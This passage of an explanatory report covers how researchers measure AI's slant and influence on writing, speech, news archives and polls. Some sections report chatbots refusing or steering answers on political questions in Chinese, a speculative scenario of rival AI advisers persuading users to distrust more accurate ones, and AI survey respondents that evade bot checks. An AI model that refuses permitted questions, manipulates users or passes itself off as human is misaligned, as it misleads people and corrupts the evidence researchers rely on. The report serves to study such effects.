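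American models share a slant on China too. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes a study in *Nature* that asked models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Evaluators rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. Someone who asked both models in Chinese could have mistaken their agreement for independent confirmation.

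The researchers also trained an older Meta model on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state. After this training, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. This shows how state media in training data could slant models from several companies at once, though not that Beijing set out to influence them.

Asking the same question in another language may reveal a slant that asking another company's model would miss. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered their answers when asked the same questions in Chinese. A difference between the answers does not by itself show which is fairer, and comparing them would not reveal a slant common to both languages.

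Some providers may lack a slant that most others share. Osmonbekov also reports on a test of ten models by Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism concerning countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14% for freer countries. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none. A user who tried several providers might have found one of these two models, so adding a provider can help a great deal if it lacks the shared slant.

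If every provider is affected, checking a claim against a trustworthy source helps more than asking another model. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, altered a number or a name in true claims and asked three small models from different companies whether each claim was true. All three accepted a false claim 3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent when a number was altered, and 18 times as often when a name was altered. When the researchers gave the same models a trusted reference for each claim, the unanimous mistakes disappeared.

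This may be why the fact-checking tests with fixed evidence found no benefit from using another company's auditor, since all the models already had the same documents. A reader who gives one chatbot the text of the housing bill may learn more than one who asks three chatbots to answer from memory. But Zhou and Lin supplied references they knew were good. With weaker search results, the models still accepted fewer false claims, but they also accepted fewer true ones. A reference also helps less with a contested question, such as how the bill would affect rents, because a slanted search might have selected that reference.

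### When providers disagree and nobody can arbitrate

When chatbots disagree, a reader can infer that at least one account is incomplete or wrong, but not which one. She can check what a housing bill says by reading it, but when the chatbots disagree about whether the bill is good for tenants, she may just trust the one she already preferred.

Governments could make such disagreements harder to resolve. In *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, Asmolov (2026) warns that countries are building national AI models partly for epistemic sovereignty, or control over what counts as established knowledge. If fact-checkers in each country rely on these models, they may reach incompatible verdicts about the same event. Russia already sponsors its own international fact-checking network, and the head of the state news agency TASS has said the network uses AI. Asmolov treats this claim as a statement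 of intent rather than proof of a working system.

People can compare national models only if they have access to a foreign one, and Russia has begun drafting a law to ban Western chatbots. Models from different countries can also omit the same facts. According to journalists' tests that Asmolov cites, Russian models avoid sensitive subjects in Chinese politics, and Chinese models restrict discussion of Russian politics. The evidence is limited, but it suggests that models can have the same omissions even when their governments' interests differ.

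Asmolov proposes that AI show how different groups interpret an event and what each account assumes, instead of delivering a verdict, though he does not think all claims are equally valid. This would make it harder for one official verdict to settle everything. It might suit the housing bill, where tenants and landlords can accept the same facts and still disagree, but it would be a poor way to settle whether an army shelled a building. Someone also has to choose which perspectives appear and how strongly the system presents each one, so the slant could be in that choice instead of in a verdict.

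Rival AIs could divide people without government involvement. In a speculative scenario known as "epistemic lock-in", each political camp adopts an AI adviser that suits its outlook. These advisers persuade their users to distrust a more accurate one. The advisers come to agree about near-term events, because people can check those and bet on them, but they disagree more and more on questions that no event will settle soon. They compete mainly for people who have not yet chosen an adviser.

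No one has shown that this is happening, but there is some experimental evidence for part of the mechanism. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a warning about ChatGPT made people resist accurate corrections. An adviser that gave such warnings about its rivals every day might have a larger effect. But people who use chatbots for news tend to follow many other outlets, and an adviser would have trouble hiding its mistakes from them.

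People can choose between rival advisers by their track records, which Goldman thought might be a novice's best evidence about experts. Someone who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still see on the day whether a prediction was right. Metaculus similarly scores AI models' forecasts against events that no AI company controls. An adviser that kept making confident false predictions would be hard to defend, even to users who liked its politics.

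Track records are less useful for judging a slant in emphasis, because two advisers can forecast equally well and still present very different facts about the housing bill. If the bill passes, its effect on rents may take years to appear, and nobody will observe what rents would have been without it.

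## What can texts from before AI reveal, and will they last?

Today's chatbots could not have slanted text that people wrote before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so that text can serve as a reference point. With a large enough collection of it, researchers can check whether writing in general has changed since then, and by roughly how much. Readers can't use old newspapers to check whether one summary of the housing bill is fair.

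### Counting surplus words

The excess-vocabulary method estimates how many documents are AI-assisted by looking for words that have become unexpectedly common. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak applied it to 1.19 million biomedical papers in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, the source of the earlier figure of almost 90%.

They started with 379 marker words that were much more common in biomedical abstracts in 2024 than in previous years. The list excludes subject-specific words, such as disease names, and keeps words that could appear in any paper, such as "these", "potential" and "delves". For each word, they calculated the share of papers that used it at least once. They then fitted a straight line to the 2018–2022 figures and extended it to 2025 to estimate how common the word would have been without AI. They attributed any use above that line to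 AI.

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, while the line predicted 33%. The surplus of 17 points understates AI use, because some of the abstracts that AI edited would have contained "these" anyway. Let β be the share of abstracts written with AI, p the share of human-written abstracts that contain the word, and a the share of AI-assisted abstracts that contain it. The share observed, q, is then a mixture of the two:

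q = (1 − β) × p + β × a

which gives

β = (q − p) ÷ (a − p)

Nobody can observe a directly, but it can't be more than 1, so

β ≥ (q − p) ÷ (1 − p)

For "these", that is 0.17 ÷ 0.67, so AI helped write at least 25% of the abstracts. The true share could be much higher. It would be 36% if AI-assisted abstracts contained "these" 80% of the time instead of always.

To get closer to the true share, Holzwarth and colleagues counted papers that contained at least one word from a set. With a large set, nearly every AI-assisted paper contains at least one of the words, so a is close to 1 and the bound is close to the true share. But if the set is too large, nearly every human-written paper contains one too, which leaves little room for a surplus. They tried sets of different sizes, discarded those with too much statistical uncertainty, and kept the one that gave the highest bound. On simulated documents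 with a known true share, the result was always within two percentage points of it.

By this measure, the share of papers with signs of AI was 19% in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, and it reached 89% in December 2025. A typical paper has about 5,000 words, and a little AI editing anywhere in it could be enough to count, so the 89% is not the share of text that AI wrote. Among passages of equal length, the team found signs of AI in 68% of those from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections. Authors interpret their results in the discussion, so AI is most common where a slant could most change what readers conclude.

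Ordinary software can count the marker words without AI. The word list came from comparing abstracts from different years, and the papers are public. An AI company that wanted to hide its influence could train its models to avoid these words, but it could not change how often scientists used them in 2019.

### Methods that rely more on AI

Mixture models also estimate the share of AI-assisted text in a collection, but they need samples of AI writing. Researchers ask a language model to write or revise some texts, measure how often each word appears in these and in human texts, and work out which mixture of the two best matches the collection. Liang's estimates for press releases came from a method of this kind. Tests on known mixtures support such estimates only if the AI text in the tests resembles what people actually produce. Two studies of the same computer-science abstracts from early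 2024 estimated that 35% and 18% involved AI. Holzwarth and colleagues attribute the difference to the models and prompts that each team used to produce its samples.

A detector such as Pangram judges one document at a time. Some detectors use a language model to measure how predictable a text is, and others learn from examples of human and AI writing. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) reviews their weaknesses. Detectors that learn from examples can fail on text from unfamiliar models or after simple edits, and they sometimes mistake writing in less standard varieties of English for AI text. OpenAI withdrew its detector because it was not accurate enough.

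Detectors can still pick out the articles or officials' statements that AI probably wrote, which word counts can't do. But whoever controls a detector could in principle let some AI-written text through. Old text, such as the government documents from 2021, can expose only a detector's false alarms. Holzwarth and colleagues left one commercial detector, Sapling, out of their review of earlier estimates because it had reported high AI use in papers from before 2022.

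### Other languages

*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) looked for similar changes in news writing. For each language, Juzek gave a GPT-4.1 model the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences from 2020 and 2021 and had it write the endings. He then compared its endings with the journalists' own. In English, forms of "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the journalists'.

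Juzek took the 20 words that the model overused most in each language and checked whether they became more common in real news between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. They did in 26 of the 34 languages. On average, their frequency rose by 15.1%, while comparison words that the model did not overuse became 4.5% less common. The overused words rose by 25.5% in English and 70.8% in German, but fell by 33.2% in Persian and 22.2% in Korean.

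The set of news sites changed from year to year, and Juzek could not correct for that because the data don't record which site each sentence came from. The comparison words reduce this problem but can't remove it. The word lists also depend on the model used to make them. Claude Haiku's preferences were similar to GPT's (a rank correlation of 0.85), but Gemini's were much less similar (0.46). A list made with GPT could therefore miss much of a rival model's influence.

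Verbs meaning "emphasise" or "highlight" were among the overused words in 24 languages, including unrelated ones. A reader who found the same change in German and Turkish newspapers might take it for a worldwide trend among journalists, when one company's model could have contributed to both.

Timing may partly explain the fall in Korean. Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, studied 398,296 abstracts and found no sign of AI in 2023. The signal appeared in late 2024, about a year after it did in the English abstracts of the same articles, and rose steeply in 2025. By 2026, a verb meaning "suggest" or "imply" appeared in 21.4% of the Korean abstracts, four times the expected 5.3%. Academic abstracts differ from news, but a study that ended in 2024 could easily have missed most of the change.

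### Why the baseline weakens

Every estimate of this kind depends on a guess about how people would have written without AI, and the guess gets worse each year. If researchers fit a line to yearly figures from 2018 to 2022, the standard formula for a straight-line forecast gives 2.3 times as much uncertainty for 2030 as for 2023. The formula also assumes the old trend would have stayed straight, which becomes harder to believe as time passes.

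A small error in the baseline can greatly change the estimate of AI use. Holzwarth and colleagues found that the share of papers containing at least one of a set of 251 marker words rose from 83% in 2022 to 95% in 2025. They estimated that AI had helped with 68% of the 2025 papers, which implies a baseline of about 84%, the share they expected without AI. If the baseline were 90%, the same formula would give an estimate of 50%.

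People also react to AI's vocabulary. Some pick it up from what they read, and AI-associated words have become more common even in speech. Others avoid words that might suggest they used a chatbot, and "delve" became less common after it gained a reputation as an AI word. Holzwarth and colleagues say it is unclear which effect is stronger, though they expect both to be smaller than the effect of AI editing. When people pick up AI's words, it becomes harder to estimate how many authors use AI. This matters less for detecting drift, because a change that spreads from AI text to human writers is still a change in the population.

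Marker words also go out of date as companies replace their models, so a drop in old ones such as "delve" could be mistaken for a drop in scientists' use of AI. Lee found that words typical of 2024 models were receding in 2026 and that others had taken their place. In papers from CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, Kosch and colleagues found that published marker words peaked around 2024 and then faded.

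A long record helps show which changes began before AI. Kosch and colleagues examined 14,262 CHI papers going back to 1982 and found that the prose had become denser and harder to read. But word choice had begun to shift before chatbots were available, so the team thinks AI sped up the shift rather than started it. They also found that vocabulary had become more varied, although many people expect AI to make writing more uniform. Papers began to share more phrases in 2021, but by 2026 the overlap had returned to its historical level.

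Researchers can also use old text to test the method. Lee ran it on years before ChatGPT, as if AI had arrived earlier, to see how large a surplus it would produce when there was no AI effect to detect. The false surplus was at most 2.2 points for single words and 2.9 points for sets of words, far below the 2026 figures. This is good evidence that the change in Korean abstracts is real.

The share of abstracts that AI touched is much less clear. For 2026, Lee's most cautious lower bound, based on a single word, was 16.1%. Using a set of words raised it to 33.0%, and the approach that Holzwarth and colleagues used gave 72.1%. These figures are compatible because the first two are only minimums, but none should be treated as a precise measure. Some of the surplus may also reflect new research topics. When Lee kept only words that three AI models all classified as matters of style, the 33.0%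 fell to 14.7%.

### From word choice to opinion

Suppose newspaper columnists use "crucial" twice as often as they did in 2021. Some may argue that it is crucial to pass a housing bill, and others that it is crucial to reject it. The increase would suggest that AI had affected their writing, but not that it had pushed them towards either side.

A high level of AI use isn't evidence of a slant, either. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that AI helped with 72% of 2025 papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers, and 37% of those from countries where most are. Much of that difference probably comes from authors who wanted help with their English.

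Some words do indicate a little about attitude. The words that Juzek's model overused in 18 languages included adjectives meaning "innovative" or "groundbreaking". If AI adds such words to reports about any new policy, it could make change sound more attractive than leaving things alone. Kosch and colleagues counted hedges, such as "perhaps", and boosters, such as "clearly", which show how confident a writer sounds. A change in these counts could reveal that writing across a field had become more certain, but it would not show which side of the rent-control debate the writing favoured, because writers on either side can be confident.

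Abdulhai and colleagues had models revise student essays from 2021. This comes closer to a test of changed meaning, because each revision can be compared with its original. It shows what models can do to a text, but not what has happened to public debate since. To learn that, researchers would have to compare the positions and facts in old and new articles on the same subject.

To study coverage of rent control, researchers might collect articles from the same newspapers in 2019–2021 and 2024–2026, keeping news and opinion separate. Before looking at any results, they would write down what to record, such as whether an article warns that rent control slows building and whether it mentions tenants who avoided eviction. People would then code the articles in random order without seeing the dates.

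The old articles alone would not be enough, because opinions about rent control can change for other reasons, such as rising rents or new evidence from economists. A comparison group of newspapers that barely use AI would help separate these causes from the influence of AI, as in this invented example.

| Articles warning that rent control slows building | 2019–2021 | 2024–2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
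| Newspapers that use AI heavily | 40% | 52% | +12 points |
| Newspapers that barely use AI | 42% | 49% | +7 points |

The second row suggests that 7 of the 12 points in the first row would have happened anyway, which leaves 5 that AI might explain. Those 5 might have another cause, because newspapers that use AI heavily tend to be smaller and may depend more on press releases. The comparison could also miss some of AI's effect if reporters who never use AI quote sources who do. Running the same comparison on two periods before 2022 would show how far the two groups of newspapers drift apart without AI.

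The test would also need about 3,100 articles in each of the four cells of the table, or roughly 12,300 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points. People could code these in about 1,000 hours, at five minutes per article. Detecting a difference of one point would take about 25 times as many articles, or more than 300,000. If many newspapers printed the same agency story, the test would need even more.

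At that scale, researchers would be tempted to let a language model do the coding. If the model overstated criticism of rent control by the same amount in every period and every newspaper, the error would cancel out when they calculated the changes. But it would not cancel out if the model coded AI-assisted prose differently from human prose, and language models tend to favor text written by other models. People would therefore need to code a random sample from each of the four cells to check that the model's errors were about the same in all of them.

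### Publishers and the Wayback Machine

A comparison like this needs the articles as readers originally saw them. Newspapers sometimes change a story after publication without saying so, and their websites usually show only the latest version. People often look for independent copies in the Wayback Machine, which belongs to a non-profit library called the Internet Archive and has saved more than a trillion web pages since 1996.

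Many publishers have begun to block the Internet Archive. In 2026, The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* reported that 241 news sites in nine countries had barred at least one of the crawlers, the automated programs the Archive uses to copy pages. By May, Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*, had counted more than 340 local outlets in the United States alone. heise online's *Fighting AI training* put their full count at 382 sites, up by more than half since January. Most of the sites belong to five large American newspaper groups.

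These counts come from robots.txt files, in which a website lists the crawlers it doesn't want. They show what publishers have requested, and crawlers can ignore those requests. The Archive said in 2017 that it would no longer always follow such requests, but heise online reports that it seems to be following the recent ones. The *New York Times* has gone further and imposed what the Wayback Machine's director, Mark Graham, calls a "hard block".

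Publishers say they want to stop AI companies from using the Archive to get their articles without paying. A *Times* spokesperson said AI companies were already using its archived articles to compete with it. The *Guardian* worried most about the Archive's API, which lets software request pages automatically and could make copying easy. Publishers also have a commercial reason, since they hope to sell their back catalogues to AI companies, according to The Conversation's *News sites are locking out the Internet Archive to stop AI crawling* (2026).

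Graham calls the Archive "collateral damage" in a dispute between publishers and AI companies. He argues that the danger comes from bulk copying of the archived pages, which the Archive limits and monitors, not from archiving them. No publisher has confirmed to Deck and Tameez that an AI company took its articles through the Wayback Machine, though a 2023 *Washington Post* analysis found data from the Internet Archive in major AI training sets. Blocking the Archive doesn't affect copies that AI companies already have.

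The dispute was unresolved when the Internet Archive last updated its public account of it, in late June 2026. By then, more than 200 journalists had signed a statement supporting the Archive. In October, the *New York Times*, Agence France-Presse and the *Economist* joined a coalition that is setting standards for how AI companies use and pay for news (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*). If publishers could rely on being paid, they would have less reason to block the Archive, but a payment deal would not by itself reopen their sites to it.

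Blocking a crawler stops new copies but does not by itself delete old ones, so articles from before AI are in less danger than the later articles researchers would compare them with. A researcher in 2030 may be able to find what a local newspaper wrote about rent control in 2019, but not what it first published on the subject in 2026. Russell and colleagues found that smaller American newspapers use AI much more than large ones, so the gaps are likely to be worst where AI text is most common.

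The *Guardian* still lets the Internet Archive's crawler copy its articles, but keeps them out of the Archive's API and the Wayback Machine's public pages, according to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026). Readers lose access for now, but a court or a researcher might one day get permission to see the copies, whereas a page that nobody copied may be gone for good.

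Web pages were already disappearing before this dispute began. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that about a quarter of the web pages it sampled from the previous decade were gone. An analysis by the Internet Archive found that its Wayback Machine had saved roughly 15% of the missing pages.

### How fingerprints and copies reveal changes

Someone who wanted to hide a change in public debate might alter old articles instead of deleting them. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and it makes such changes much easier to detect. One common method, SHA-256, produces 64 characters for a headline or a whole book. Anyone who runs the program on the same file gets the same code, but changing "may slow construction" to "will slow construction" produces a completely different one. With a sound method, nobody can find a second text that produces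 the same code.

The fingerprint also needs a reliable date. A library could calculate an article's fingerprint in 2026 and print it in a newspaper or send it to several other libraries, so that the library could not secretly replace it later. If the article still produced the same fingerprint in 2030, readers would know that the text had not changed since 2026. They would not know whether someone had altered it before 2026, so a fingerprint is more useful the earlier it is made.

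A library with a million articles can print one code instead of a million. It joins the articles' codes in pairs, calculates a new code from each pair, and repeats this until only one is left, which takes 20 rounds. Printing that final code fixes the contents of the whole collection. To prove later that an article was in it, the library supplies one code from each round, and anyone can combine those 20 codes with the article's own to recalculate the final one.

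A fingerprint can show that an article has changed, but restoring the original requires an unaltered copy. Suppose three libraries hold the same article, and the wording is "may slow" in one copy and "will slow" in the other two. The majority could be wrong, because both of those libraries might have copied the same web page after someone changed it, in which case they count as one source. A dated fingerprint could resolve this by showing which version existed on that date. Copies held by different owners in different countries are also harder for one company or government to alter together.

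Two accurate copies of a web page often have different fingerprints because the advertisements have changed. Archives therefore need to fingerprint exactly what they saved and compare the wording of the article separately. A fingerprint also can't reveal an article that no archive collected. If an AI system slanted an article before the archive saved it, the fingerprint can only show that the slanted version hasn't changed since.

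### Reaching the archive without AI

Suppose an archive holds 500 articles about rent control from 2019, half favourable and half critical. A reader asks an AI search tool what newspapers thought of rent control that year. The tool gives her ten articles, eight of them critical, and a summary saying that most newspapers were sceptical. Every article is genuine and matches its fingerprint. But the fingerprints show only that the articles are unaltered, not that the tool chose a representative sample, and they don't cover the summary because it is a new text.

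One result like this could be chance, since about one in twenty random selections of ten articles would include at least eight critical ones. To find out, the reader needs access to the archive that does not depend on the tool. She could pick 50 articles from a complete list using random numbers. Her estimate of the share that were critical would usually be within 14 points of the truth, close enough to tell 50% from 80%. A search that returns every article containing "rent control", in order of date, would also help. It would miss articles that used other words, but she would know the search rule and could try other terms.

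Most readers won't do this, so a few researchers would have to do it for them, and they need far more articles than a reader does. The limits on bulk downloads that keep AI companies out of the Wayback Machine can also slow a researcher who wants to count words in 100,000 news stories. Biomedical papers are much easier to study because PubMed Central, the public collection that Holzwarth and colleagues used, lets anyone download its open-access papers in bulk. Local news about a housing bill has no equally open collection if publishers keep the Archive out.

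## Can people and texts that AI has not touched still be sampled?

To work out how much of a change in opinion AI caused, researchers need an estimate of what people would think today if chatbots had never arrived. An archive of what people wrote before chatbots existed can't provide that estimate. Researchers usually get it from a comparison group, which here means people the AI system has not reached.

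Suppose everyone uses the same slanted assistant, and support for rent control falls by three percentage points in two years. Unlike in the earlier example, there are no newspapers that barely use AI to serve as a comparison, so people can measure only the total fall. AI might have caused all of it, none of it, or a larger fall that was partly offset by other events making rent control more popular.

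The comparison between users and non-users can be written as a sum:

measured gap = E × (1 − s) + b

E is AI's effect on the people who use it, and s is the share of that effect that also reaches non-users, for example through friends and newspapers. The last term, b, is the gap that would exist between users and non-users without AI. Researchers want to know E, but s rises as AI spreads, so the measured gap can shrink while AI's influence grows. When s reaches 1, the measured gap equals b.

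### Possible comparison groups

People who choose not to use AI are the easiest group to find, at least for now, but they differ from users in other ways. People who get news from chatbots tend to follow the news closely, so non-users may hear less about a housing bill from any source, and their opinions may change less for that reason alone. Non-users are also exposed to AI, because someone who has never opened a chatbot can still read the AI summaries above search results.

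Places that adopt AI later offer another comparison. In Lee's study, signs of AI appeared in Korean abstracts about a year after they appeared in English ones, so for that year Korean writing could have served as a rough comparison for English. Some countries have gone without ChatGPT for longer. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) lists China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the places where it was not accessible. But those governments also restrict much else that people read, and China has its own chatbots, so a difference between Russian and Italian opinion, for example, would reveal very little about ChatGPT.

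A ban or an outage cuts off keen and reluctant users alike, so it matters less who chose to use AI. But most bans and outages end quickly, and people look for ways around them. Randomly assigning people to go without AI is more reliable, because it makes b zero on average. But only volunteers take part, heavy users may be the least willing to volunteer, and some participants will use AI anyway. Participants also still live among people who use AI, so s may still be large.

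### Italy's ban and other withdrawals

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban four weeks later, after OpenAI responded. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared Italian software developers with Austrian and French ones, using public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% for two working days and then recovered. Italians also searched more for virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location, and made more use of the anonymity software Tor. The economists suggested that developers had lost time finding ways to evade the ban.

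The 50% figure refers only to the chance that a developer released a version of some software on a given day, which fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%. The fall appeared only among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, and three broader measures of their activity showed no significant change.

In 2024, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper with an analysis of more than 36,000 developers over the first four working days of the ban. Experienced developers' overall output showed no systematic change, although they did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers were about 10% *more* likely to record some output in the first two days. The later result deserves more weight because its sample is larger, but the reversal shows that findings from a few days' disruption can be fragile.

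The ban also did not create a group without AI, because GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, kept working, as did the rival chatbots Claude and Bard. Opinions would be harder to study this way than software because they respond more slowly. Hackenburg and colleagues found that more than a third of a conversation's persuasive effect remained after a month, so a slant that had built up over a year would not disappear during a four-week ban.

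Outages are shorter still. One at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT and many other services in November 2025. To study a longer interruption, Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten heavy users in South Korea to avoid language models for four working days (*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, 2026). The participants put off tasks, accepted rougher writing and found ordinary web searches laborious. One participant normally switched from ChatGPT to Grok for another perspective rather than ask a person. During the four days, some participants asked people for help, and two found them more helpful than AI.

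Taking AI away therefore changes more than the slant people are exposed to. Texts from those four days would probably be hastier than usual and cover only what couldn't wait, so they would be a poor guide to how the same people would write if they had never had AI.

Former users may not return to their old habits either. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave 61 students creative tasks, such as listing unusual uses for everyday objects, on seven consecutive days. About half the students used ChatGPT, but only from the second day to the sixth. It made their ideas more original, but this advantage disappeared on the seventh day. It also made their ideas more alike, and this effect lasted. On a scale where 1 means identical, average similarity was about the same in both groups at the start (0.35 and 0.36). A month later, it was 0.39 among the former ChatGPT users and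 0.33 among the others.

The later figures come from one task, thinking of uses for a sponge, with about 30 people per group, so a few students with similar answers could have produced the difference. If the result holds up, people who give up AI can't serve as a sample of people it hasn't influenced. A researcher would need people who had never used it much, and such people are harder to find every year.

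### What people say without a script

Unscripted speech is one of the few kinds of new text that AI has almost certainly not written. A speaker in an unrehearsed conversation has to come up with a word like "delve", whereas a chatbot can put it into an essay that the named author barely reads.

In an early study, *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined 1,000 machine-learning conference talks and found that words typical of AI, such as "significant", were becoming more common. But the speakers may have used AI to write their scripts, so later researchers turned to podcasts.

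Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, collected about 11 million words of conversation from before 2022 and as many from after it, with equal numbers of episodes from each of 17 podcasts. Of 20 words that AI overuses, 14 became more common and six less common. The average increase was about 23%. For the words' synonyms it was about 3%, which could be chance. One of the clearest increases was in "align", perhaps because the guests were discussing how to align AI with human values.

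Many of these words were already spreading before ChatGPT, so AI's use of them may reflect a trend that people started. Anderson and colleagues did not settle the cause because they had no way to observe how people would have spoken without AI.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, used other words to estimate how common the words ChatGPT favours would have been in speech without it, a technique known as synthetic control. They used 824,634 podcast episodes that software had classified as unscripted, with about 90% accuracy. For each favoured word, they took several words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids and combined their frequencies in proportions that matched the favoured word's monthly frequency before ChatGPT's release. They then used the same proportions to estimate the word's frequency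 after the release.

In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than its synthetic control between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common and eight became less common. The researchers repeated the analysis with 28 false release dates, all well before the real one, and found that the average change in these words was close to zero.

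Their experiment shows how the words might spread. In it, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot secretly instructed to prefer certain words, such as "mug" over "cup". The players then did unrelated tasks for three minutes and described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

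The false release dates are hard to explain as ordinary language change, and the experiment rules out that the chatbot was merely following the players' existing tastes. AI has therefore probably influenced how some people speak, but it is less clear how many. In a sample of podcasts on all subjects, "delve" was only 9% above its synthetic control, and in sports podcasts it was 7% below. Ordinary change must also have played a part, since people also pick up words from each other. Someone who says "delve" may have got it from a colleague who got it from ChatGPT.

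The rise in "delve" didn't last in speech or in writing. In the last six months of the data, which end in April 2026, its use in speech was 35% below its synthetic control in the sample covering all subjects. A population can apparently notice and reverse a change this easy to spot, though it probably helped that newer models use the word less. If people gradually came to give builders' interests more weight than tenants', no single word would reveal the change.

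Synthetic controls might also help with opinions. When no unaffected people are left, there may still be unaffected topics, so researchers could compare opinion on questions where an assistant leans one way with opinion on questions where it is even-handed. They would first have to establish the lean without relying on the assistant. For rent control, they would also need topics on which opinion had risen and fallen with support for rent control in the past. Views on rent control depend partly on rents, so a sudden rise in rents could make the comparison unreliable.

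### How many people would it take?

The size of the expected effect largely determines how many people a study needs. If d is the difference between two groups' average opinions, measured in standard deviations, the usual formula is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. The eight-week persuasion trial found shifts of 0.034 for covert argument and 0.36 for one open conversation. The second is about ten times as large, so detecting it takes about a hundredth as many people.

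| Shift to detect | Measured only afterwards | Earlier answers, correlation 0.8 | Earlier answers, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.034 | 13,600 per group | 4,900 per group | 2,600 per group |
| 0.36 | 120 per group | 44 per group | 23 per group |

The last two columns show what researchers gain by asking the same people the same question beforehand. Most of the variation in people's views of rent control existed before the study began. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of r, the earlier ones account for r² of the variation in the later ones, and the required sample shrinks to 1 − r² of its original size. At a correlation of 0.8, researchers need 36% of the original sample.

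The saving in interviews is smaller because everyone answers twice. If the correlation between the two answers is 0.8, the total for two groups falls from about 27,200 interviews to 19,600. Below a correlation of about 0.7, the extra round adds more interviews than it saves. The saving is much larger if an existing panel answered the question years ago, because half of the interviews are already done, but those early answers can't be collected after the fact.

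Yes-or-no questions discard information. With one, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group, or in each of two polls taken before and after the change, to detect a one-percentage-point change in support for a policy that half the public supports.

These figures assume that AI has not affected the comparison group. If half of AI's effect reaches non-users, the gap between the groups is half as large, and detecting it takes four times as many people, or about 54,000 per group. Even with unlimited AI users for comparison, a study would need about 6,800 non-users to detect a shift of 0.034. If only 5% of adults were non-users, finding that many in a random sample would take about 136,000 interviews.

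A larger sample does not remove b. If users and non-users would have drifted apart by 0.05 standard deviations anyway, a survey of a million people would give a precise estimate that was still off by 0.05.

### Are the survey respondents still people?

Large samples help only if the answers come from people. In *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, Dimock (2026) lists fake respondents and simulated AI surveys among pollsters' difficulties, though he says polls have not become worse.

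Fake respondents mainly threaten opt-in surveys, which anyone can join online, usually for a small payment. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of the standard checks for bots and inattentive people. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that completing a survey from a link is much easier than staying in a commercial panel, where an AI respondent would also need a believable account history. They argue that nobody has shown AI contaminating real surveys on a scale that matters. One of them works for Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, and another used to advise it.

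Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes the main field test, which Prolific also funded. Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In an earlier trial, it caught all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Because that trial included so few people, the detector's true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 2.4%, so most of the responses it flagged outside Mechanical Turk might have come from people. It could also miss AI systems unlike the five in the trial. Westwood points out that outsiders can't test the detector because Prolific has not released it.

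The flagged responses were of poor quality, whereas real chatbots did better on the survey than people did, so the flagged responses probably came from older automated scripts. This suggests that few chatbots were taking these surveys at the time, but the lead researcher acknowledges that this could change quickly.

People who cheat are a better documented problem. Mercer's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) analyses an opt-in survey of 11,114 Americans from November 2024. Ten percent of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 18% in all said yes to at least one of four nearly impossible claims. Only 1% of written answers looked like AI, though subtler ones may have gone unnoticed. Screening improved the data but didn't fully solve the problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection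 Is Humans, Not Bots* describes social networks where people trade tips on getting into surveys for money.

A few fake respondents can hide or imitate the small shifts in opinion that matter here. Suppose half of real people support rent control, while fake respondents, who tend to agree with everything, say yes 80% of the time. If the share of fakes rises from 10% to 15%, measured support rises from 53% to 54.5% although nobody has changed their mind. If AI respondents ran on the model whose slant researchers wanted to measure, the survey would also record that slant as public opinion.

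### Simulated and invented polls

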